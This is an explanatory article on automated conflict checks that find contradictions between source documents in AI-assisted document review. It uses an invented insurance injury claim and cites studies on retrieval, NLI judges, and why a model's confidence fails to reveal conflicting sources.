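# Finding contradictions between source documents before human review: how conflict checks work and whether they prevent wrong decisions

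## Conflict checks in document work and the errors they target

A conflict check is an automated step that looks for disagreements among the documents an AI system works from and reports them to a person before that person makes a decision. AI systems now read insurance claims, contracts, medical records and policy libraries, and pass a summary or a proposed decision to a reviewer, who checks it and makes or approves the decision. The documents come from different people at different times, and sometimes they disagree, which is called a source conflict. The system may then follow one document and leave the other out of its summary. If it followed the wrong one, the reviewer receives a confident error, which is a wrong output that the model gives with high confidence.

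Conflicts between source documents often arise during routine updates. *CLASH*, a paper on contradictions in policy documents by As Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), gives the example of someone revising one policy but forgetting a related one, which leaves employees with two deadlines for the same form. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 random facts from English Wikipedia, had an AI tool flag suspicious ones, and confirmed by hand that 23 (3.3%) contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. This rate is a lower bound because the tool may have missed some contradictions. In a larger set of conflicts they collected, more than half were mismatched numbers, and 42% of those mismatches were off by one, often in a date or year. Claim files are written by different people with different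 habits, so the Wikipedia rate may not apply to them.

### Fetching and comparing passages

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches text relevant to a question and gives it to a language model to write the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and fetched five or ten of them for each question during training. The method was attractive because anyone can inspect or replace a store of documents, whereas a model's own memory is hard to update. The systems fetch and compare passages, which may be sentences, clauses or chunks of a page.

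Fetching usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage. Passages with similar content get similar lists. The model that As Sami and colleagues used produces 768 numbers per clause. Similarity search computes the embedding of the question and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

Closeness here means similarity of topic. "The injury occurred on 3 March" and "The injury occurred on 13 March" would have nearly identical embeddings. González and Díaz (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* that contradictory passages may therefore receive comparable scores. This helps a conflict check because the search tends to retrieve both passages together, but the scores don't show whether the passages disagree.

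Detecting a contradiction between two texts requires comparing their meaning. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one test pair from 2009, the text mentions "the Swedish car manufacturer Volvo" and the second statement contradicts it by calling Volvo a Finnish company. In another, the text gives case numbers for an illness in two Chinese provinces, and the second statement says the provinces are close together, which may be true but is left open by the text. In a conflict check, two passages that might contradict each other are called a candidate pair, and the model that decides whether they do is called the judge.

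Recall is the share of real contradictions that a check finds, and precision is the share of its reported contradictions that are real. If a file holds ten contradictions and a check reports one, correctly, its precision is 100% and its recall 10%. A similar gap appeared when Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, asked Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, whether sets of documents contained a contradiction. With a plain prompt, its precision was 90% and its recall 30%, so it was usually right when it reported a contradiction but missed most of the sets that contained one.

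### An invented injury claim

In this invented case, a worker claims for an injury under an insurance policy that starts on 10 March. The employer's report lists the injury date as 3 March, but a hospital note lists it as 13 March. The AI summary reads "13 March, covered", with 95% confidence and a citation to the hospital note. The citation is correct because the note is in the file and contains that date.

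Suppose the insurer runs a citation check, which takes a claim from the answer, opens the cited document and tests whether the text there supports the claim. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes a version in which a citation counts as correct if any chunk of the cited document entails the claim. The hospital note entails the claim that the injury happened on 13 March, so the summary passes. The reasoning about cover also passes, since 13 March falls after 10 March. A careful reviewer who clicks on the citation repeats the same test and gets the same result. Neither the check nor the reviewer opens the employer's report.

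Semnani and colleagues attribute the gap to fact verification's usual assumption that the documents in a collection are consistent, which means the search can stop at one piece of supporting evidence. A search for inconsistencies has to continue until it finds a contradicting passage or has no sources left to check. In their example, the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a title in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title's creation to 1492, the year of his birth. A fact-checker who opened only one of the pages would have had no reason to doubt it. Research datasets have the same problem. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems, 7.3% of the claims labeled "supported" had contradicting evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia.

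A conflict check on the injury claim would put the two dates side by side and show that the policy started between them, so the worker was covered on 13 March but not on 3 March. The comparison does not settle which date is right. A clerk at the employer may have dropped a digit, the hospital may have recorded the day of the visit instead of the day of the injury, or the worker may have given the later date knowing when the policy began. But the conflict gives the reviewer a reason to call the employer before approving the claim.

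Without a separate check, a model may not report that its sources conflict. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 309 questions together with documents that contradicted each other. GPT-4.1 acknowledged the conflict in 18.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1, the best of them, in 44.3%. These models are well behind the current ones, so the figures are better evidence of the problem than of today's rates. Recognition was higher where the prompt included rules for handling missing or conflicting evidence, although the researchers did not assign those rules at random. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), a later test of seven models, found that they consistently favoured evidence that came earlier in the text. In the injury claim, that could make the outcome depend on the order in which someone scanned the pages. The model's 95% confidence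 would not reliably reveal the conflict either, since a model's confidence often stays high when its sources disagree.

### From sentence pairs to whole collections

Conflict checks grew out of research on pairs of short texts. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), from a European research network, describes a task in which systems judged whether a reader could infer the meaning of one text from another. For instance, that a politician visited Peugeot's car factory entails that Peugeot makes cars. According to *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, contradiction had no separate label until the organisers piloted a three-way judgment in 2007 and moved it into the main task in 2008. The 2009 challenge also had systems search a set of documents for supporting sentences. *The Fact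 Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), extended that search to Wikipedia, where systems had to find evidence to check claims from a set of 185,445 written by people. A system earned full credit for the right label and one complete set of evidence, so it could stop searching there, and the same stopping rule lets the injury summary through. Work on whole collections drops that rule, which requires many more comparisons. Twenty documents make 190 pairs, and the 1,755 clauses in one of the policy collections that As Sami and colleagues used make just over 1.5 million.

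### Three kinds of disagreement

Researchers use "knowledge conflict" for several problems, and a tool that handles one may not help with another. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes conflicts between the supplied text and the model's memory, conflicts within the supplied text, and conflicts within the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes the last type as appearing when a model answers the same question differently after it is reworded. Document work needs a slightly different division.

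Source against source is the subject here: 3 March in one document, 13 March in another.

A source-against-memory conflict is a contradiction between the file and what the model learned in training. For example, a policy might give workers 60 days to report an injury, while most policies in the training data gave 30. A model that writes "30 days" has used the figure from its training instead of the one in the file.

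An answer-against-source conflict is a mismatch between the output and the documents, whatever the cause. For example, the summary might give 15 March, a date that appears in none of the documents. The usual measure is faithfulness, which Miao and colleagues compute as the share of claims in a response that the retrieved text supports.

Comparing the answer with the file will catch "15 March". It will also catch "30 days", because the override leaves a claim in the answer that no document supports. It will not catch "13 March", because a document gives that date. González and Díaz saw a milder form of this problem in their own tests, where several answers matched the reference answer even though the retrieved text contained a direct contradiction. Anyone who looked only at those answers could not have known that the evidence conflicted.

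### From a conflict to a prevented error

Finding a conflict prevents nothing by itself. In the injury claim, five things have to go right:

- The search has to bring up both dates as a candidate pair.
- The judge has to call them a contradiction, and not wave the later one through as a date of admission.
- The system has to put the conflict in front of the reviewer instead of filtering it out or leaving it in a log.
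- The reviewer has to notice it and take it seriously, against the pull of over-reliance, which is the tendency to accept an AI output when it is wrong.
- The reviewer has to settle on the right date.

Take 1,000 files in which the AI followed the wrong document. The rates below are invented, and none of them looks bad.

| Step | Success rate | Errors still on course to be prevented |
|---|---|---|
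| Conflict found | 80% | 800 |
| Judged correctly | 90% | 720 |
| Shown to the reviewer | 75% | 540 |
| Noticed | 80% | 432 |
| Resolved the right way | 75% | 324 |

Of the 1,000 errors, 324 get corrected and 676 go through. Perfect search would raise the number corrected only to 405, so a buyer can infer little about how many decisions will change from a developer's report of excellent recall.

Multiplying rates like this assumes that success at one step does not change the odds at the next, which is probably false because some conflicts are easy at every step and others are hard at every step. Suppose half of the conflicts always pass all five steps, and the other half have a 50% chance at each. The average rate per step is 75%, and multiplying five such rates gives 24%. The true share of prevented errors is 52%, because the easy half all get through. Dependence can also make the multiplied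 estimate too high. A developer can raise the share of conflicts found by reporting more doubtful pairs, but the extra false alarms may teach reviewers to skip the warnings. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) traces false alarms to passages that share a topic but make no comparable claim, and reports that they increase as passages contain more claims. Rates from separate studies are therefore a rough guide at best, and it is better to measure the final decisions directly.

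The table also leaves out the errors a conflict check can cause. In many files with a source conflict, the AI will have followed the right document, and a reviewer who sees the conflict may then switch to the wrong one. A fair test of a conflict check has to subtract those cases from the errors it prevents.

### Errors that leave no conflict

Even a very good conflict check cannot prevent some wrong decisions, such as those based on files in which all the documents agree and are wrong. If the hospital clerk had copied the date from the employer's report, and the employer had it wrong, both documents would give the same false date. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, all the clinicians who responded said that copying text between notes can increase errors, and some admitted forgetting to update what they had copied. Web pages can also repeat a single source. In *Benchmarking and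 Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent, all of which had passed a test of correctness. In 33.2% of them, several of the cited pages went back to the same original source, which Zhao and colleagues call false corroboration. A conflict check will pass documents that agree, even if they all repeat one source.

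The other group comes from files in which the deciding document is missing. The sensible response is for the system to abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to a person. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that all the models it tested often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the retrieved text was insufficient. Miao and colleagues tested models on 227 questions with gaps in the evidence. The best declined to answer 42.7% of the time, and another only 6.6%. With the handling rules, all 13 models recognized conflicts better, but only two clearly improved on questions with gaps. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is because a contradiction appears in the text, while spotting a gap requires judging what should be there. However, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a comparison on small models in which an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was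 missing, though not when it was misleading. If the employer never sends its report, the injury file contains only one date, 13 March, and a conflict check has nothing to compare it with. A list of the documents that every claim must include would expose the gap.

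## Why a model's confidence does not reveal conflicting sources

The AI summary of the injury claim gave "13 March" with 95% confidence, although another document in the file gave the date as 3 March. In tests on small open models, confidence fell only slightly when documents disagreed, so the insurer could not rely on low confidence to pick out the files a person should check. There is less evidence on the largest models, and most of it concerns related questions.

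### Measuring confidence

Developers usually get a confidence figure in one of two ways. They can tell the model to add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer (its stated confidence), or they can read its token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, then "yes" has 90% of their combined probability. Many commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so their users have to rely on stated confidence.

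The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 95%, but it gets 48 right, or 80%, so the gap is 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence averages 65% and it gets 26 right, or 65%, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the questions, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

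A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help identify errors. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has an ECE of zero, but a reviewer cannot use that confidence to choose which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

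ECE can also be low when a model is badly overconfident on a few files. In an invented example, a model reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 claim files. The documents agree in 950 of the files, and the model gets 912 of those right (96%). The documents conflict in the other 50, and the model gets 30 of those right (60%). The ECE over all the files is only 0.008, but confidence is 35 points too high on the files with conflicts. A developer's calibration figure for ordinary files is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated the model is on the files that a conflict check is for.

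### Health questions with contradictory documents

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested how models' confidence responds to conflicting sources. The study used 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. On vaping, for example, one page warned of a lung disease and the other called vaping "not something harmful at all". The researchers ran six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and computed confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), making them far smaller than the leading models. The table shows averages across the six.

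| Pages supplied | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 |

With only the incorrect page, the models were wrong more often than right, and their confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. They did better with both pages than with only the incorrect one, but no better than with no pages. When the correct page came first, accuracy was about the same as with no pages, and when the incorrect page came first, it was 11 points lower.

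Confidence responded to the conflict, but not enough. When Han and colleagues took the correct page and added the incorrect one after it, average confidence fell by 4.8 points and accuracy by 9.1. When they put the incorrect page in front, confidence fell by 6.0 points and accuracy by 20.2. When they started with the incorrect page and added the correct one, average confidence changed by less than a point in either order. Four of the six models became more confident when the correct page went in front, even though the text now contained a contradiction. Han and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence often reflects whichever document dominates its answer. In the injury claim, the 95% may mean only that the hospital's date dominated the model's answer.

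Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate with the correct page first. The accuracy gap was 19.3 points for Phi-4 but only 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be chance. Average confidence differed by about one point between the two orders. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes when the correct page came first and no when it came second, and its confidence rounded to 100% both times.

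A simple conflict check that ran every file twice, with the documents in opposite orders, and flagged any answer that changed would have missed most of the conflicts in these questions. Every question had a conflict, but on average 81% of the answers stayed the same.

Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to claim files. The models could answer only yes or no, so they couldn't mention the conflict. They also got 82.4% of the questions right without seeing any pages, so what they had learned in training probably helped them choose an answer. No model learned in training when a particular worker was hurt, so accuracy on a conflicting claim file could well be lower.

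### Adding a conflict signal to confidence

Han and colleagues also built a score for deciding when a system should abstain:

score = (1 − α) × c − α × r

Here c is the model's confidence, r is an estimate of the risk that the answer is confidently wrong, and α sets the balance between them, which the researchers fixed at 0.5. The system answers the questions with the highest scores and passes the rest to a person. If two answers have a confidence of 0.95, but the estimated risk is 0.1 for one and 0.7 for the other, their scores are 0.425 and 0.125, so the second goes to a person first. The risk estimate comes from a detector, a small statistical model trained on 80% of the questions. It uses the language model's confidence measures and the embeddings of the question and pages to learn to identify wrong answers that had more than 70% confidence.

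On the remaining questions, the score did better than confidence alone. With both pages supplied and the incorrect one first, it raised accuracy on the answered questions by 3.6 points when the system aimed to answer three quarters of the questions, 10.4 points at half and 14.4 points at a quarter. With only the incorrect page supplied, the corresponding gains were 7.2, 20.4 and 33.4 points.

Some of these comparisons are uneven because the two methods answered different shares of the questions. In the incorrect-first condition, a confidence cutoff was meant to let through a quarter of the questions, but it let through 74% for one Qwen model and 66% for another, probably because so many of their answers tied near full confidence. For the other four models, both methods answered about the same share, and the average gain was still 13 points.

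A bigger problem is that Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each evidence condition. They trained the incorrect-first detector only on questions in which the incorrect page came first and tested it on more questions of that kind, but in a real claim file nobody knows in advance which document is wrong.

They also trained a version without using information about which answers were wrong. It was trained to predict when confidence would fall more than 30 points below its level with the correct page alone. This version did worse than the model's raw confidence. In the incorrect-first condition, its AUROC was 0.581, compared with 0.655 for raw confidence and 0.725 for the separately trained detector. With only the incorrect page, the figures were 0.460, 0.478 and 0.718. This is not surprising, because the version relies on confidence falling sharply when the evidence is bad, and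 adding an incorrect page lowered confidence by an average of 6 points at most.

Prompts with only the incorrect page contained no conflict between sources, but the separately trained detector did about as well on them as it did with two pages. It must have been detecting something else, perhaps topics that these models tend to get wrong. The score looks more like a predictor of confident errors on one set of questions than a conflict check. A fairer test would be to train a single detector on a mixture of conditions and try it on files of unknown type.

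### Training a model to respond to contradictions

Stated confidence has the same weakness. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage containing the right answer, then added two AI-written passages that supported a wrong one. In the two 8-billion-parameter models they report, average stated confidence stayed about the same, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 31.6% for one and 35.1% for the other. Adding irrelevant passages instead raised confidence, which is a concern for long claim files, where most pages are unrelated to the question.

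Liu and colleagues then trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to follow three rules:

- If the passages contradict each other, answer from memory, with the confidence that memory alone would justify.
- Ignore irrelevant passages.
- If no passage helps, answer from memory.

The training used about 2,000 examples. In each, the model judged every passage, then whether the passages together pointed to one answer, and only then gave its answer and confidence. Averaged across four sets of questions, the four models' expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.37–0.44 to 0.26–0.34. All four remained above 0.25, the level above which calibration is unsatisfactory according to a threshold Liu and colleagues cite.

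Training on only the answers and confidence figures, without the judgments about passages, helped two of the models less and made the other two worse. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model compare the passages before it answers, which a conflict check also does.

The first rule suits general knowledge better than document work. It might help with the injury claim, because the model has no memory of the worker and its confidence should drop. But if two documents in a policy library give different deadlines, a model that falls back on memory may answer with a third deadline that neither document supports. Even if the model reported a well-calibrated 50% confidence, the reviewer would not know which documents disagree and would have to search the file to find out why the confidence was low.

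### Whether models mention the conflict

Even if a model's confidence is misleading, its answer could still mention that the file contains two dates. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, tested whether models do this. They hid three incompatible statements, such as three different capitals for the invented country Xaltruvia, in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text and asked for the capital. No answer was correct, so the sensible reply was to point out the contradiction. Eight open models and two small OpenAI models gave a single answer 82.6% of the time on average. They mentioned more than one possibility in 14.2% of cases and declined or expressed uncertainty in 3.1%.

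Kurfalı and Östling later summarized this work as showing that language models in general do not identify the conflict. The original paper reports that the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception. In a trial on 50 documents, they consistently detected the contradiction and typically refused to commit to one answer. The researchers did not test them further, partly because of the cost, so the main figures describe open models and small commercial ones. An earlier study, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), had also found that three closed models tended to express uncertainty when given conflicting evidence.

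However, GPT-4.1 usually failed to acknowledge conflicts between business documents in tests by Miao and colleagues. Three different capitals named for one country are probably easier to notice than a mismatch between two business records, so the larger models may do worse in ordinary work than they did in the 50-document trial.

When the models did pick one statement, repetition strongly influenced their choice. Repeating a statement five times multiplied the odds that a model would choose it by 2.3 for Llama-3.3-70B and by 63 for Llama-3.1-8B. If hospital staff copied a wrong injury date into several notes, a model could choose that date for the same reason. Position mattered too, but some models favored later statements and others avoided them. The six models Han and colleagues tested all did better with the correct page first. To give the most reliable document the most influence, a developer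 has to find out which position the model in use favors.

In their talk *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı and Östling (2026) listed three possible reasons why a model's answer omits a conflict between sources. The model may never represent the conflict internally, it may represent it and then lose it, or repetition, position or wording may override it. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by testing answers alone. If the second or third is right, they might be able to detect the conflict in the model's internal activity even when neither the answer nor the confidence shows it.

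### Newer and larger models

Researchers have not yet shown whether the leading models' confidence also stays high when sources conflict. The available tests of newer models measure either whether they mention a conflict or how reliable their confidence is in general.

In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) inserted two conflicting names into news articles, such as two names for the original singer of an invented band. They then asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, who the person was. In texts of about 1,000 words, when the prompt told it to answer with only the full name, GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of the 2,400 queries with articles in two languages and in 2 of the 600 with articles in one language. Without that instruction, it gave both names in 1,113 of the 3,000 queries (37%).

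The instruction thus explains much of the failure to report conflicts. Many document systems impose a similar limit, because a form with one box for "date of injury" has no room for a second date. Adding a field for conflicting values would be an easy improvement but not enough, since GPT-5.2 still gave a single name in 63% of the open-ended queries. These tests used the lowest reasoning effort, though, and Östling and Kurfalı caution that the results may not hold for the best models at full effort.

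A source's language can also affect whether a model chooses it. In texts of about 25,000 words, language decided GPT-5-mini's choice between an English source and a Russian one in 97 comparisons, and the model chose the English source in 93 of them. An insurer that handles claims from several countries would need to test for this.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) is the most relevant test of leading models' confidence. Sánchez gave six models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 41 questions about an invented collection of finance and insurance documents. All six were less accurate, by 4 to 18 points, when they had to search the whole collection than when they received only the relevant documents. Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. But on simple questions about charts, GPT-5.6-sol's stated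 confidence averaged 97.9% and it was right 97.1% of the time, so good calibration on an easy task evidently does not carry over to a harder one. The test was hard because the models had to find the evidence, not because they had to choose between conflicting sources, and some of the paper's conclusions depended on how the answers were graded.

Other results are more encouraging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, and that more reasoning effort generally helped. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, while the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score in the study, 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence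 for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that redesigned prompts improved the calibration of models that judged whether a text was faithful to its source, and that the newest commercial models lost little or no accuracy.

Stated confidence can be unreliable even in very large models. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested it in five models with 229 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The best AUROC on standard medical exam questions was 0.869, where 0.5 is chance. On specialist questions, the five models' scores ranged from 0.408 to 0.614, so confidence was close to useless for most of them.

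Other ways of measuring uncertainty have similar problems. She and colleagues also sampled five answers to each specialist question from a smaller model and checked whether the answers agreed. This did little better than chance (AUROC 0.522) because the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. The same could happen in the injury claim if the order of the pages leads the model to choose 13 March every time. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty by how many answer options a system could not rule out. More accurate systems were usually less uncertain, but this did not hold when the search returned irrelevant text.

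Confidence may also reflect how familiar a subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) studied conflicts between supplied text and a model's memory. The confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama was more closely related to how famous the person or thing was than to whether the model had known the fact. For Claude, the two mattered about equally. Neither fame nor prior knowledge shows whether the documents in a file agree.

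An insurer could use a few hundred closed claims to test whether its own system's confidence reveals conflicting sources. It would run some files with a known source conflict and some without through the system, then compare confidence and accuracy between the two groups. If accuracy is much lower in the files with conflicts but confidence is not, the insurer should not use confidence to decide which files a person reviews.

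## Deciding whether two passages contradict each other

In the injury claim, the employer's report and the hospital note record facts, while the insurance policy sets rules. Contradiction means something slightly different for each kind of document.

Under the definition used by As Sami and colleagues, two rules contradict each other if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. If one clause gives the department head final approval of leave requests and another gives it to the HR director, they conflict, because every leave request falls under both clauses and only one person can have final approval. A leave policy for a university's faculty and a stricter one for its temporary staff don't conflict, because no employee falls under both.

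Two passages can conflict in only a narrow range of cases. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) took dosing thresholds and minimum ages from US drug labels and paired each with an altered value, which produced 166 conflicts. If one label sets a minimum age of 6 and another sets 12, they disagree only about children aged 6 to 11. A judge that tried the two rules on one typical patient could easily miss the conflict.

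Two statements of fact contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the same entity, attribute and time. In the injury claim, the entity is one worker's injury and the attribute is its date. Researchers often use a looser test. *When Reviewers Lock Horn* (2023) follows a 2008 definition by De Marneffe and colleagues, in which annotators imagine two documents from the same time and decide whether it is "very unlikely" that both passages are true. Some looseness is necessary because a reader can reconcile almost any two passages by supposing extra facts, such as that the worker had two accidents ten days apart.

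The definition for rules misses some conflicts that involve permissions. Sami and colleagues found two University of South Florida regulations on employees without permanent status. One allows the university to dismiss them with no right to file a grievance, and the other lets them file one if the university misapplies a regulation. An employee who never files a grievance satisfies both, but the regulations conflict once someone files one and an official has to accept or reject it. For document work, a more useful test is whether the two passages would lead to different decisions on the same file.

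### Near misses

Rules for different populations often look like contradictions. The University of South Florida has twelve regulations for faculty and thirteen for staff. In the search by As Sami and colleagues, pairs of one faculty rule and one staff rule made up 15.4% of the candidates, and 19.8% of those left after a small language model screened them. The model therefore kept these pairs at a higher rate than other pairs, although a rule for faculty cannot contradict a rule for staff.

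According to As Sami and colleagues, the most common false alarm occurs when the exception to a rule is in the next clause. Suppose a policy requires receipts for all expenses, and its next clause exempts meals under $20. Another policy that pays for meals under $20 without receipts contradicts the first clause alone but agrees with the two clauses read together.

A superseded version is harder to classify. If the 2024 version of a policy gives workers 30 days to report an injury and the 2026 version gives 60, only one applies at a time. The judge needs the date each version took effect and the date of the injury, because an injury in 2025 falls under the older version. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a test built on replaced clauses, in which every case has its own date and jurisdiction. If a file does not show which version was in force, the reviewer should see both.

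How much two numbers can differ without contradicting each other depends on what they are for. A letter that puts a repair at "about $12,000" agrees with an invoice for $11,870, but a payment record of exactly $12,000 contradicts the invoice. Allowing larger differences would reduce false alarms but also hide real errors, since many of the mismatched numbers that Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia were off by only one.

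Two people can also share a name. If two hospital notes for "J. Martin" give different blood types, they may describe two patients, and a date of birth or patient number would settle it. If they do, the reviewer still needs to know, because one of the notes is in the wrong file.

### Types of contradiction

*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) plants six types of contradiction in AI-written legal documents. Of the examples below, the authority one is invented, the process one is from real university policies studied by As Sami and colleagues, and the other four are from *LegalWiz*.

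| Type | Example | What might reconcile the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | A $12 million surplus; a $5 million deficit | They cover different years |
| Temporal | Starts 15 January; starts at the end of the first quarter | They describe different phases |
| Authority | The department head has final approval; the HR director has final approval | They cover different requests |
| Process | Report discrimination on the Equal Opportunity Report Form; report it on the Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form | One form has replaced the other |
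| Policy reversal | Remote work is mandatory; remote work is not permitted | They cover different staff |
| Specificity | Applies globally; applies only to Asia-Pacific | A later amendment narrowed the scope |

Specificity is the most loosely defined type of contradiction. Mantravadi and colleagues define it as one statement being more general or narrower than the other, which also covers ordinary exceptions. As Sami and colleagues count a specific provision only if it contradicts the general rule, not if it merely narrows it. A check that uses the broader definition will probably report more exceptions as contradictions.

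### Conflicts that need a third document

Some contradictions, which Gokul and colleagues call conditional contradictions, appear only when three documents are read together. In one of their examples, a family always goes somewhere tropical in winter according to one document, and skis every winter according to another. Both can be true, but not if the family takes only one vacation a year, as a third document states.

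The same could happen in the injury claim. Suppose the employer's report puts the injury on the day after the worker started, the hospital note gives 13 March as the injury date, and a payroll record gives 2 March as the start date. Any two of these can be true, but not all three. A judge that compares two passages at a time will find no contradiction. Comparing three at a time takes much more work, since 20 documents make 1,140 triples, six times the number of pairs.

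There is little good evidence on how well models find such conflicts. Gokul and colleagues used test cases written by a language model, and annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of the 40 they checked. Gokul and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the conflicts. But in one published case, the first two documents are identical word for word, so no third document could make them contradict each other. Some of the other cases may not contain a contradiction either.

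### How a judge reaches a verdict

An NLI classifier is a fairly small model that has learned from sentence pairs with human labels. It reads two sentences together and computes a probability for each of the three NLI labels. It gives no reasons, and it knows nothing about the documents beyond those two sentences. A prompted language model costs more to run but can follow instructions and explain its verdict. Mantravadi and colleagues combine them:

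1. A similarity search selects up to five candidate passages for each sentence.
2. The classifier labels each pair and gives its confidence.
3. Pairs that it labels as contradictions, or labels with confidence of 0.7 or less, go to GPT-4o.
4. GPT-4o considers whether the sentences make opposing claims about the same subject, whether they are logically incompatible, whether both could be true in the same context, and whether they cover different aspects of one topic. It returns a verdict, a short reason and a confidence figure.
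5. The system combines the two verdicts into a score and reports a contradiction if it exceeds 0.5.

The score is:

score = (c₁ × v₁ + c₂ × v₂) ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two confidence figures, and each v is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. If the classifier reports a contradiction with confidence 0.8 and GPT-4o rejects it with 0.9, the score is 0.8 ÷ 1.7, or 0.47, so the system reports nothing. Whenever the two disagree, the result is the verdict with the higher confidence. This is a weak way to choose between them, because a classifier's probability and a language model's stated confidence are not on the same scale.

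The combination still did better than either model alone. Human annotators had labeled 100 pairs from within single documents and 306 pairs from different documents.

| Judge | Precision, one document | Recall, one document | Precision, two documents | Recall, two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 37% | 82% | 16% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 76% | 32% | 88% |
| Combined | 89% | 89% | 66% | 76% |

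The two-document rates imply that 51 of the 306 pairs were real contradictions. GPT-4o found 45 of them but raised 96 false alarms, while the combination found 39 and raised 20. The recall figures are probably too high, because the 306 pairs include only those that at least one method flagged or that the researchers planted. Accidental contradictions that every method missed are therefore not counted.

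In one error that a person would probably avoid, the combined system labeled two sentences as contradictory. According to the first, the company automatically sends out summaries once someone submits them, and according to the second, two people must approve summaries before submission. A company can do both, because the approval comes before the submission.

Written instructions can replace much of the training that a classifier needs. *Detection of Contradictions and Inconsistencies in Regulatory Documents using Prompt-Engineering*, by Schumann, Marx Gómez and Pargmann (2026), compared seven language models and three prompts on real company regulations. With 26 detailed rules in the prompt, the best F1 score was 0.851, against 0.862 for a classifier trained on labeled examples. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. An insurer with no labeled examples could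 therefore start by writing its own rules for populations, exceptions and effective dates.

### What surrounding text changes

Many near misses disappear once the judge can read the text around each passage. In tests by As Sami and colleagues, the judges saw the same candidate pairs twice, first as isolated clauses and then with the five clauses on either side. In a local government's policies with 100 planted contradictions, GPT-5.1's false alarms fell from 29 to 5. In the university's regulations, with 50 planted contradictions, they fell from 29 to 6. Phi-4, a much smaller model, had accepted every candidate pair when it saw the clauses alone. With context, its false alarms in the government policies fell from 214 to 9.

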